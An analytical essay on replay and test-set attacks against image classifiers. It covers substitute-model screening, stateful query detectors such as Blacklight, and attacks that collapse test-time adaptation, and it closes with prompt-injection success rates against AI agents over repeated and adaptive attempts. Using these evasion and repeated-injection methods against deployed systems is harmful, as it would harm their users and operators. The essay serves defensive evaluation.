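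The 7.1% is only as reliable as the estimate of b, which came from a ten-step search for harmful perturbations. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) later showed that perturbations within the limits ALP was meant to withstand could cut its accuracy to 0.6%. That leaves almost no benefit, so no realistic share of attackers would justify the defence.

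Models on RobustBench have been tested against stronger attacks, and the best of them do well by the same calculation. The top-ranked model is 1.10 points less accurate than the table's ordinary CIFAR-10 model on ordinary images but 73.71 points more accurate under attack, so it is worthwhile once about 1.5% of inputs come from attackers. For the adversarially trained model from 2018, the threshold is about 15%.

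Gilmer and colleagues say the comparison would also work for the test-set attack but don't carry it out. Over a long deployment, replay makes both models fail almost every time, and the top-ranked robust model fails slightly sooner. The benefit b is then just below zero, so the defence isn't justified at any share of attackers. A developer who expects both kinds of attacker may still want the robust model, because it helps against one and is only slightly worse against the other.

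Robust accuracy is more useful when attackers can't freely choose their starting point, as in Goodfellow's example of intruders who wear patterned glasses to fool a face recognition system. If they can test a copy of the system at home, the error rate on perturbed faces estimates the share of people who could get in with the right pair of glasses. If that rate is one in a thousand, the intruders have to find someone with a suitable face who is also willing and able to do the job. Goodfellow calls this a mitigating factor, not a complete defence.

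### Screening on a different model

An attacker who has no copy of the target model can still screen images in private if other models make the same mistakes. The attacker collects images that a substitute model gets wrong and tries them on the target. If the target gets a fraction t of them wrong, the attacker needs 1/t tries on the target, on average, to find one it misclassifies.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 unaltered photographs, in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They ran photographs that users had uploaded and tagged through ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on ImageNet. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), they deleted every image that the network got right or got wrong with low confidence. They also removed by hand images that contained several objects. The remaining photographs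 belong to 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

This is nearly the screening phase of a test-set attack, carried out on a large scale against a private model. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it classified only 2.17% of the images correctly. An attacker who had screened on the old network would need 1.02 tries on average to find a mistake in the new one, compared with about 4 using ordinary ImageNet photographs. The collection would also defeat the memorisation defence for a long time, because the new network gets more than 7,300 different images wrong.

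A substitute and a target with the same design and training data are as similar as two networks can be without being copies. Small changes to training didn't help much. Training on images redrawn in different artistic styles raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, and pretraining on a large collection of scenes lowered it to 1.56%. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the image networks of the time shared weaknesses.

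A larger difference in training data matters more. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) tests a bigger network of a related design. When trained only on ImageNet, the network classified 10.2% of ImageNet-A correctly. The largest version first trained on Instagram photographs got 61.0%. An attacker would still need only 2.6 tries on average to find an image that this version misclassified. But it also misclassified roughly one in seven ordinary ImageNet photographs, so using the images selected with ResNet-50 shortened the search by a factor of less than three.

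*CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a later model, trained on very large collections of labelled and captioned images, scored 90.2% on ImageNet-A and 86.3% on ordinary ImageNet. An attacker would therefore need about 10 tries to get an error with ImageNet-A images, but only about 7 with ordinary ones. The comparison is imperfect because choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000. Still, there is no sign that selecting images ResNet-50 misclassifies would help against this model, so a collection of past errors can become less useful when the target changes enough.

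A substitute can also help an attacker against a model that abstains only when its confidence is low. Hendrycks and colleagues built a second set, ImageNet-O, from images of things outside ImageNet's classes, such as verdigris, the green coating on old copper. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that these images reliably led models to answer confidently, although none of the available labels was right.

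### What a filtered test set measures

Hendrycks and colleagues deleted every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, so it scores zero on the images they kept. It would score zero whether it misclassified half of all photographs or one in a million. Testing a model on a set collected from its own mistakes therefore has the same effect as replaying them, and the score doesn't measure how often the model makes mistakes or how long the search for them took. Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set without such a filter, and accuracy on it fell by only 11 to 14 percentage points.

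Another model's score on a filtered set depends on how many mistakes it shares with the model used to filter it. Suppose model A misclassifies 500 of 10,000 photographs, and a researcher turns those 500 into a new test. Models B and C might then score as follows.

| Model | Accuracy on all 10,000 | Mistakes shared with A | Accuracy on the filtered set | Tries with ordinary photographs | Tries with A's mistakes |
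|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 500 | 0% | 20 | 1 |
| B | 96% | 250 | 50% | 25 | 2 |
| C | 92% | 100 | 80% | 12.5 | 5 |

Model C appears far more reliable than B on the filtered set, although it makes twice as many mistakes overall. C is the harder target if the attacker can screen only on A, but B is harder if the attacker can test ordinary photographs on the live model. Choosing between them therefore requires knowing how the attacker will screen.

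Filtering also collects labelling errors. If a user tags a photograph incorrectly and the model classifies it correctly, the photograph stays in the set because the answer and the tag disagree. If 1% of tags are wrong and the model misclassifies 23% of photographs, about 3% of the photographs that remain will be there because of a bad tag. With the same error rate in the tags and a model that misclassifies only 2%, the share is about a third. These photographs are useless to an attacker, since the model's answer is right. Manual checks can remove them, and CoCa's 90.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A suggests that most of the labels in that set are correct. But the apparent mistakes of a more accurate model need more checking.

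Language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 of them using two leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

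The 60% figure applies only when both models are wrong, so it is not the same as t. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer needs to know how often the target fails on questions the substitute gets wrong. The 60% matters more for a targeted attack, where the target must also give the same wrong answer the attacker saw during screening. For example, if the target fails on half of the substitute's mistakes and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those failures, it repeats 30% of the mistakes exactly, and the live search takes a little over three tries on average.

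The correlation among accurate models is harder to interpret because part of it may come from questions with a wrong answer key, on which every good model would appear to make the same mistake. If most of the correlation is real, however, better models make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them. Finding mistakes by screening on a substitute would then take longer as models improve, but the target would be more likely to make each mistake found.

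## Experiments on models that remember or adapt

Goodfellow argued in 2019 that a defended model has to keep changing, but he had no experiments to support this. Researchers have since tested models that store past queries and refuse similar new ones, and models that keep training on the inputs they receive. Storing queries can stop replay, although these systems were designed to stop something else. Training on incoming data tends to make replay more harmful, because the model trains on its own wrong answers as if they were correct.

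### Storing past queries

Most query-memory defences target a black-box attacker who finds a harmful perturbation by trial and error. This attacker submits thousands of slightly different versions of one picture and uses each answer to choose the next. The versions look alike, so a defender who keeps past queries can detect the search while it is still running.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed what they believed was the first defence of this kind, which keeps a separate history of queries for each user account. An attacker could easily fool a pixel-by-pixel comparison, since shifting a picture slightly changes most of its pixels, so they used a neural network, the *similarity encoder*, to turn each picture into a list of 256 numbers. They trained it to give similar lists to a picture and its rotated, shifted or brightened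 copy, and different lists to unrelated pictures. For each new query, the system finds the 50 most similar queries in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the system flags the query and the service cancels the account.

Chen and colleagues chose the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if someone submitted them all in random order. They concede that a real service might need a lower rate. If every honest query had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a customer who sent 1,000 images would have a 63% chance of losing their account. The risk is probably smaller for most customers, because a short query history contains fewer images that a new one could resemble.

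They ran two standard attacks against the system. Both eventually succeeded every time, but one set off 288 detections on average and the other 6,377. An attacker who loses an account at each detection would need that many accounts to produce a single altered picture. Both figures work out at one detection for every 51 queries, which is the fastest possible rate because the system needs 50 stored queries before it can calculate an average and clears the history after each detection. Attacks designed to disguise the queries still set off at least 82 detections on average.

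Query-memory defences differ mainly in how they compare inputs, as *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) observes. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, replaced the encoder with a fingerprint that is much cheaper to compare. For a CIFAR-10 picture, their system, also called Blacklight, works as follows:

1. It rounds every colour value to a coarse scale, which removes very small changes.
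2. It lays out the picture's 3,072 colour values in a line and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. It turns each run into a large number with a *one-way hash function*. Identical runs always give the same number, but nobody can practically work back from the number to the run. The defender mixes in a secret value so that attackers can't calculate the numbers themselves.
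4. It keeps the 50 highest numbers as the picture's fingerprint.

If a new fingerprint shares more than 25 of its 50 numbers with any stored fingerprint, Blacklight rejects the query. It compares queries across all accounts, so opening a new account doesn't help an attacker.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on each of four image tasks, at a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. It detected every attack. Against four of the five methods, it raised its first alarm after two to seven queries on average and flagged at least 95% of all queries. It took 19 to 48 queries to detect the fifth method, which moves more slowly. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the system of Chen and colleagues, which can flag only one query in 51, flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries. Between 78% and 100% of attackers got past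 it when they continued from a new account after each detection.

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) describe how later attackers defeated such detectors by adapting their methods to them.

### Catching a search or blocking a replay

A test-set attack produces a different pattern of queries, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system does nothing against an attacker who is content with any misclassified picture. Their classifier was 92% accurate, so this attacker would need about 13 natural pictures to find a mistake. At the price Google then charged for classifying images, those 13 pictures would cost two cents, while Chen and colleagues estimated that producing one perturbed picture without being caught would cost about $1,500.

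Those 13 pictures have nothing in common, so a system that looks for similar queries should not flag them. The replay that follows is easier to detect because it submits exact copies. Blacklight always gives the same picture the same fingerprint, so the second submission of a picture matches the first on all 50 numbers.

| What the attacker sends | Detector of Chen and colleagues | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
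| Thousands of altered versions of one picture | Flags about 1 query in 51 | Flags most queries |
| Different natural pictures, in search of a mistake | Rarely flags any | Rarely flags any |
| One known mistake, from one account | Can't flag the first 50 queries | Rejects the second submission |
| One known mistake, from many accounts | Can't flag the first 50 queries on each account | Rejects the second submission, whatever the account |
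| Many different known mistakes, once each | Rarely flags any | Rarely flags any |

Only the first row comes from experiments, and the others follow from how the two systems work. If each account has its own history, an attacker who already knows a mistake could get about 50 wrong answers from each new account, or 10,000 from 200 accounts. Each of the two standard attacks needed more than 200 accounts to produce one altered picture. Sharing one history across accounts is therefore much more important against replay than using a sophisticated measure of similarity.

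Blacklight is close to a working version of Goodfellow's memorisation defence, but it can reject near-copies as well as exact ones. Li and colleagues added noise to the attack queries, or shifted and rotated them, and Blacklight still detected every attack that succeeded. But they counted an attack as detected if Blacklight flagged a single query out of thousands. To block replay, it would have to flag every copy of the misclassified example. They didn't measure what share of near-copies it rejects, so that remains uncertain.

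Li and colleagues suggest erasing Blacklight's stored fingerprints about once a day to save space. These resets hardly help an attacker who is still searching for a perturbation. When Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who stops at each rejection and resumes after the next reset, the fastest attack needed 1,092 resets, or about three years. But the resets do help an attacker who already has a misclassified picture, because each one lets the attacker use that picture once more. Their CIFAR-10 model misclassified about 850 of the 10,000 test pictures. An attacker with that test set and a copy of the model could submit those 850 pictures every day, and the model would get nearly every one wrong.

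*MalProtect* (2023), a similar defence for malware detectors, drops its oldest queries as new ones arrive instead of resetting its history. Like Blacklight, it treats queries from all users as one stream. An attacker would have to wait for a misclassified example to drop out of the history before using it again, and the wait depends on how many queries the defender can store.

### False alarms and what they rule out

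The false-alarm rates of 0.1% come from benchmark pictures, which are nearly all different. Real users send the same popular picture, or several shots of one scene. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises systems that compare queries one pair at a time, because honest queries can be very similar. Lee and colleagues give the example of consecutive frames from a security camera. In their tests, an earlier detector had a false-alarm rate of 42%.

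Attempts to reduce false alarms can make a system vulnerable to replay again. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes a team in a malware detection contest that considered storing every file its system received. The rules allowed a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, and the organisers might resubmit harmless files to check it, so the team decided to compare new files only with those the system had already judged malicious. This works against an attacker who keeps modifying a file that the system has caught, but it would miss a replayed malicious file that the system had judged harmless the first time.

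The system of Lee and colleagues may have the same gap. It first finds groups of similar queries, then checks whether the model's confidence scores follow a pattern over time. A perturbation attacker produces such a pattern by using each answer to choose the next query, while camera frames don't depend on the model's answers. Adding this check kept false alarms to 6% or less, and the system still caught every attack they tried. But an attacker who replays a known mistake isn't responding to the answers either. Lee and colleagues didn't test replay, so it is unclear whether their check would detect it.

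### Models that write their own labels

The learners in the theoretical work received the correct label after a mistake, which a deployed model rarely does. *Test-time adaptation* continues training without correct labels to help a model cope with new conditions, such as a camera that starts producing grainy pictures. In *continual* test-time adaptation, this training never stops. The model classifies each incoming batch, treats its own predictions (called *pseudo-labels*) as correct labels, and adjusts its parameters to fit them.

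Many methods add *augmentation*. They make randomly altered copies of each picture, for example by flipping it, rotating it or changing its colours, and train the model to give the copies the same label as the original. This is sensible when the label is right, since a rotated rifle is still a rifle. But if the model has labelled the rifle a broom, it learns to label the altered copies as brooms too.

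Many methods also slow the process down by keeping two versions of the model. A *student* trains on each batch, and a *teacher* moves a little way towards the student after each step. If θ stands for the teacher's parameters and θ′ for the student's, the update is

θₜ = α θₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) θ′ₜ

With α = 0.99, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the student at each step. With α = 1 it never moves, so there is no adaptation.

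### How resubmitted mistakes move the boundary

*R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) tests an attack called "Reusing Incorrect Predictions", which resubmits misclassified pictures to a model that remembers or adapts. The attacker has a set of labelled pictures and chooses one class as the victim. After each batch, the attacker saves any pictures of that class that the model got wrong and resubmits pictures from this collection in later batches. The attacker doesn't alter any pictures and sees only the model's answers, so this is a test-set attack with a different aim. Someone could do it by accident, by repeatedly resubmitting a picture that the model keeps getting wrong.

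Hoang and colleagues first explain the effect with an artificial problem in which each example is a single number. Examples from the left-hand class cluster around −1 and those from the right-hand class around 2, with the same spread, so the best cutoff is 0.5. Suppose the attacker has found an example at 0.4 that belongs to the right-hand class. The model labels it "left". Augmentation makes copies with random noise added, including one at 0.6, and the model trains on that copy as a "left" example too. This moves the cutoff to the right. The model now also misclassifies right-hand examples at 0.55, which it used to get right, and the attacker can submit those next.

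In a 120-step simulation, the model ended up putting almost everything in one class, which researchers call *collapse*. Without augmentation, the cutoff moved but the model didn't collapse, and with augmentation but randomly chosen examples, the model was fine. According to Hoang and colleagues, a collapsed model can't recover by adapting further, so the operator has to restore the original parameters.

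They then attacked seven published adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which are versions of standard benchmarks with artificially degraded pictures. Each attack used pictures with impulse noise, which looks like scattered specks, and lasted 500 rounds of 64 pictures. They ran the attack ten times per method, each with a different victim class. The table shows the average error over all classes during the 500 rounds, without and with the attack.

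| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation (fixed model) | 72.9% → 72.9% | 39.4% → 39.4% | 81.6% → 81.6% |
| CoTTA | 31.1% → 34.2% | 42.6% → 43.8% | 75.2% → 75.9% |
| RMT | 28.7% → 35.0% | 33.7% → 41.6% | 71.8% → 75.0% |
| PeTTA | 33.9% → 47.0% | 36.3% → 46.2% | 74.4% → 81.7% |
| EATA | 29.5% → 34.9% | 29.3% → 42.5% | 75.7% → 75.7% |
| RoTTA | 44.9% → 58.7% | 37.5% → 53.5% | 81.1% → 82.4% |
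| ROID | 28.4% → 37.2% | 28.9% → 47.3% | 70.6% → 75.4% |
| TRIBE | 45.4% → 55.0% | 36.1% → 56.9% | 77.4% → 79.8% |

These figures measure harm to the model as a whole. Hoang and colleagues don't report the replay error rate, which is the share of the attacker's own submissions that the model got wrong. It was presumably very high, since the attacker sent known mistakes to a model that was learning to repeat them. Replay against a fixed model, as in the first row, makes nearly all of the attacker's submissions fail without changing the error rate on everyone else's pictures. If the model adapts and other people use the same copy, their error rate rises too.

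The harm also spreads well beyond the victim class. ROID's average error on CIFAR-100-C rose by 18.4 percentage points. The dataset has 100 classes, so the error would have risen by only 0.7 points if ROID had misclassified every picture in the victim class and treated the other 99 classes as before.

Part of that rise may come from the grouping of pictures by class rather than from the model's mistakes. Every attack batch contained pictures of a single class, whereas the batches in the comparison without an attack were presumably mixed, and adaptation methods often struggle when similar pictures arrive together. Hoang and colleagues don't report a run with single-class batches of correctly classified pictures, which would separate the two causes. Their attacker also supplied all 32,000 pictures in a row, and on a busy service, honest users' pictures would dilute the attack.

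Even under attack, models that adapted often did better than the fixed model. On CIFAR-10-C, all seven adaptation methods made fewer mistakes than the fixed model, because the noise had harmed the fixed model so badly. On CIFAR-100-C, all seven did worse than the fixed model under attack, although six had outperformed it when there was no attack. Whether adaptation is worthwhile therefore depends on how much conditions have changed since training, as well as on how likely an attack is.

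### Why some methods held up

Hoang and colleagues name CoTTA and EATA, two of the earliest methods, as the most resistant, and note that EATA trains without augmented copies. They conclude that the attack can succeed only against methods that use augmentation, but their own table doesn't fully support this. On CIFAR-100-C, the attack raised EATA's error from 29.3% to 42.5%, a larger rise than RMT's, even though RMT uses augmentation. Only CoTTA stayed within about three points of its normal error on all three benchmarks, and on CIFAR-100-C it did worse than no adaptation even without the attack.

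The evidence about augmentation is better in a separate set of experiments, in which they changed one part at a time in a simple method similar to CoTTA. All of these used CIFAR-10-C:

- **Augmentation.** Training rules that used altered copies suffered more than rules that didn't. The damage grew with the strength of the alterations, and the strongest of the five levels they tried is the one that researchers typically use.
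- **Source of the pseudo-labels.** The model was safer when the slow-moving teacher supplied the labels than when the student did.
- **Speed.** Slower updates reduced the damage, but only α = 1, meaning no adaptation, removed it entirely.
- **Batch size.** The attack worked with batches of 8 to 256 pictures. Larger batches made it stronger up to about 64, after which the effect levelled off.

The update formula suggests why slowing the updates isn't enough. After 500 steps at α = 0.99, the original parameters make up only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, of the teacher. At α = 0.999, they still make up 61% after 500 steps, but only 0.7% after 5,000. A model that updates ten times more slowly therefore takes a persistent attacker about ten times as much work, but it also takes ten times as long to adapt to a grainy camera.

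Hoang and colleagues also tried three ways of keeping the model close to its original state. One mixes labelled pictures from the original training set into the adaptation. Another penalises the model when its internal representation of a class drifts away from the original. The third blends some of the original parameters back in at every step, so that their share can't shrink to nothing. Each reduced the damage, but none prevented it. ROID already includes the blending, and its error on CIFAR-100-C still rose more than any other method's except TRIBE's.

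More recent work has mostly studied attackers who craft special inputs. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) cites experiments in which a few malicious inputs substantially degraded an adapting model. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) attributes the vulnerability to the fact that adaptation "implicitly trusts the incoming data", and describes an attack that makes the model fail only on inputs carrying a particular trigger. An operator who watched only the overall error rate would probably miss it. The defence in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) withstands perturbations computed on a different model, but collapses against those designed with the defence in mind. Replay involves no perturbations, so these results don't show how well the defence would work against it.

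### Defences that adapt and then forget

"Adaptive" also describes defences that do extra computation on each input before classifying it. Some try to remove any perturbation from the input, and others adjust the network's internal activations. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine of these defences against perturbations on CIFAR-10 and found all nine weaker than their inventors had reported. One had a reported robust accuracy of 51.02%, but Croce and colleagues measured 3.7%. That defence also took 518 times as long as the underlying model to classify an image.

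Four of the nine defences lowered the robust accuracy of an already robust model by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points. The largest improvement was on a non-robust model, from 0% to 33.7%, and ordinary adversarial training does much better. Croce and colleagues consider the approach promising, but they found no significant advantage over defences that do not adapt.

The experiments on these defences don't cover replay, but the defences' design largely determines whether it would work. Most start afresh with every input and apply the same rule, however much computation that takes, so a picture gets the same treatment on its five-hundredth submission as on its first. These defences are therefore fixed models, some with a random element, and replaying a picture they reliably misclassify will keep producing errors.

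### How fast a model would have to change

A model that changes during use resists replay better when the changes depend on something the attacker can't falsify, such as a correct label or the fact that an input has appeared before. Changes that depend on the model's own answer make replay more effective, because the attacker has picked an input the model gets wrong.

The two approaches could work together. A memory like Blacklight's could keep repeated pictures out of the adaptation process, which would remove most of the inputs that the attack by Hoang and colleagues relies on. It could also send repeated pictures to people for labelling, as Goodfellow proposes, instead of rejecting them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a million different pictures from honest users would produce at most about 1,000 unnecessary label requests. A popular picture would need a label only once, after which the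 service could classify it correctly every time. Nobody in this literature has tested such a combination, and it would not stop an attacker who has many different misclassified pictures and sends each one once.

Goodfellow hoped for a model that changes unpredictably as a whole, so that attackers can't reuse known mistakes. He adds that there may be a limit to how fast a model can change without losing accuracy, and that limiting queries could keep attackers from finding mistakes faster than the changes remove them. The exact formula for the replay error rate shows how fast attackers find mistakes. If each change makes every mistake the attacker knows useless but leaves the test error at 2%, the attacker has to start a new search after every change.

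| Attacker's submissions between changes | Replay error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6% |
| 50 | 38% |
| 500 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The operator of a model that changes once a day would therefore need to limit each attacker to about five submissions a day across all of their accounts.

Real changes to a model would probably remove far fewer mistakes than assumed in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 from a new random start, which is an obvious way to make a model unpredictable, and the new network still misclassified almost 98% of the pictures they had collected from the old one's confident mistakes.

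## Contests and repeated-attempt tests

Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which the attacker fails. A contest can instead count a single mistake, on any image the attacker chooses, as total failure. Brown and colleagues proposed such a contest for image classifiers in 2018. Evaluators of language models have mostly settled on a milder test that measures how often an attacker succeeds within a fixed number of attempts.

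### One mistake loses

In the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest, some teams would submit classifiers, called defences, and others would try to break them. A defence had to label each picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. Brown and colleagues chose this task because people find it easy and because existing models could get a perfect score on a random test set.

*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) describes a contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. It suggests taking new photographs, rendering 3D scenes or using an image generator. The rules therefore allowed a plain test-set attack, in which someone photographs birds until the defence classifies one as a bicycle.

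A picture would count only if at least three people checked it and all of them were certain that it showed one of the two objects and not the other. The object would also have to be real, complete, unobstructed and large enough to fill half the picture. These checks exclude the ambiguous inputs that made Goodfellow doubt whether test error could ever fall far enough to stop the replay of misclassified examples, so a model with no errors is at least possible on this task.

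The main rules were these:

- A defence had to answer on at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures and get all of those answers right. It could abstain on the rest, and on anything an attacker sent.
- Attackers received the trained model and all its code.
- One confident wrong answer on a valid picture broke the defence.
- The first defence to survive 90 days would win half of the prize money. The other half was for attackers.

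Each team could submit only ten attacks a day, because people had to check the pictures. That limit hardly slows the search, since attackers can screen pictures on their own copies of the model and submit only the ones it mislabels. If they try a million suitable photographs in 90 days, a defence has an even chance of surviving only if it confidently mislabels fewer than about 7 in 10 million. That is about a fourteenth of the error rate a fixed model needs to hold replay to 5% over 10,000 submissions. Abstention makes this target less difficult to reach, because a defence can refuse any picture that looks even slightly unusual.

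The contest also included a replay test. The organisers planned to publish the attackers' pictures every week, and a new defence could enter only if it withstood all the pictures already published. A team could pass this test by storing those pictures and abstaining on exact copies. The rule therefore kept out only defences with publicly known mistakes, and the 90 days of new attacks were a more meaningful test.

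Before paying the main prize, the organisers would also rerun every attack. This matters for a defence that answers at random, which might have got a picture right the first time by luck.

### The contest never left its warm-up

Before the main contest, Brown and colleagues ran a warm-up against three fixed attack programs. Two searched for small perturbations, and the third tried rotations and shifts. They expected some teams to beat these programs without building a robust model, and wrote such a defence themselves to show it was possible. It added random noise to each picture and always reported complete certainty, which hid the information the attacks relied on. These few lines of code completely stopped both perturbation attacks.

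The table gives the leading results from the contest's GitHub page. All scores are accuracies at 80% coverage, so a model could abstain on a fifth of the pictures.

| Defence | Clean pictures | Common corruptions | Rotations and shifts | First perturbation attack (SPSA) | Second perturbation attack (Boundary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
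| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95% |
| Undefended network trained on ImageNet | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4% |
| Undefended network trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8% |

The undefended ImageNet network made no mistakes on clean pictures, so an attacker who only resubmitted those pictures would have failed. It misclassified almost every perturbed picture.

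Qin and Uesato's perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the Boundary attack used only 100 pictures. By the formula Carter and Woolson give for small medical trials, zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, and a single failure would have been enough to lose the contest.

In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were preparing to launch the full contest and that an advisory board was checking an entry from Qin and Uesato, who claimed to have solved the warm-up. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a catalogue entry that preserves this note, dates the last change to the project's files to 17 September 2020. Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples* still showed the same date in December 2025. The full contest apparently never ran, so nobody knows whether any defence would have lasted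 90 days.

### Success within k attempts

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same attack prompt can fail on one run and succeed on the next. Each prompt therefore has its own success rate, as does each input to any model with random outputs.

Evaluators therefore often report *success within k attempts*, the share of attack goals that the attacker reaches at least once in k tries. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

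1 − (1−p)^k

With p = 1%, this is 14% for 15 attempts and 63% for 100. The formula works only if p is the same for every attempt. Prompts differ a great deal, so the probability for repeated attempts can't be reliably calculated from an average p measured over many prompts.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 attack prompts. One succeeds 80% of the time and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 0.8%, which would reassure most people. The table shows the results for four attackers who use their attempts differently.

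| Attempts | New random prompt each time (the formula with p = 0.8%) | One random prompt, repeated | Each prompt once, in random order | The right prompt, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 80% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 96% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 1.0% | 8% | Practically 100% |
| 100 | 55% | 1.0% | 80% | Practically 100% |

The formula is exact for an attacker who picks a prompt at random for each attempt and may repeat one that has already failed. It greatly overestimates the chance of success for an attacker who keeps repeating one random prompt, since that prompt almost certainly doesn't work, and greatly underestimates it for an attacker who knows which prompt works.

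An attacker who tries the prompts on the list in random order, starting again if necessary, first succeeds after about 76 attempts on average. If the attacker then repeats the successful prompt for the rest of 10,000 submissions, the replay error rate is about 79%, roughly a hundred times the average the evaluator reported.

The error in the second column arises only when some prompts are better than others. If each prompt is repeated k > 1 times, the average success within k attempts is then lower than the formula's value for the average p, because repeating a prompt that never works adds nothing and repeating a very good one adds little once its success is near 100%.

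### What developers and evaluators report

Most of the recent figures concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. This isn't strictly a test-set attack, because attackers write the texts specifically for the attack, but they still have to search for one that works and can then reuse it.

Anthropic includes prompt injection tests in its *system cards*, the documents it publishes about new models and their safety evaluations. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports tests of an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. Without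 extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. On a newer benchmark, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

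The table compares these results with the formula's predictions. Its last row comes from an independent benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026).

| Test | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Practically 100% |
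| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Jain and colleagues, three models together | 0.3% | 11.4% within 15 | 4.7% |

All of Anthropic's results are below the prediction, as expected if some goals are much easier to reach than others. The Opus 4.5 figures fit a simple split in which 37% of the goals are out of reach and each attempt at the others has a 7.5% chance of success. This would give a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Other mixtures would fit too, but no single value of p comes close. The split matters more to a defender than the average, because more attempts would soon reach most of the other goals but would not help with the 37% that are out of reach.

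Jain and colleagues' results exceed the prediction because their attacker learned from its failures. They used three language models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as both attackers and defenders in 21 tasks, with five battles for each combination. The attacker had up to 15 attempts per battle and could see the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started each attempt with no memory of the previous ones. The attacker succeeded on the first attempt in only 3 of the 945 battles, but succeeded within 15 attempts in 108.

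A separate experiment suggests that learning between attempts made most of the difference. In 36 battles, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts succeeded 13 times. Without that information, it never succeeded, even with 15 attempts. Reports of success within k attempts are therefore incomplete unless they state whether the attacker could learn between attempts.

The number of successes found also depends on which models attack and what qualifies as a success. Against each defender, the three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best of them alone, in three times as many battles. When Jain and colleagues scanned the defenders' entire output for forbidden strings, including strings inside refusals, the total rose from 108 to 152.

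Developers don't all publish comparable figures. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score on known attacks, Meta reported on one public benchmark, and Google published no figures for prompt injection. Schneier on Security quotes attack success rates within 15 attempts, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but these come from Anthropic's comparison. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and two government institutes, which makes a biased design less likely. Figures from an organization that doesn't sell one of the models would still be better.

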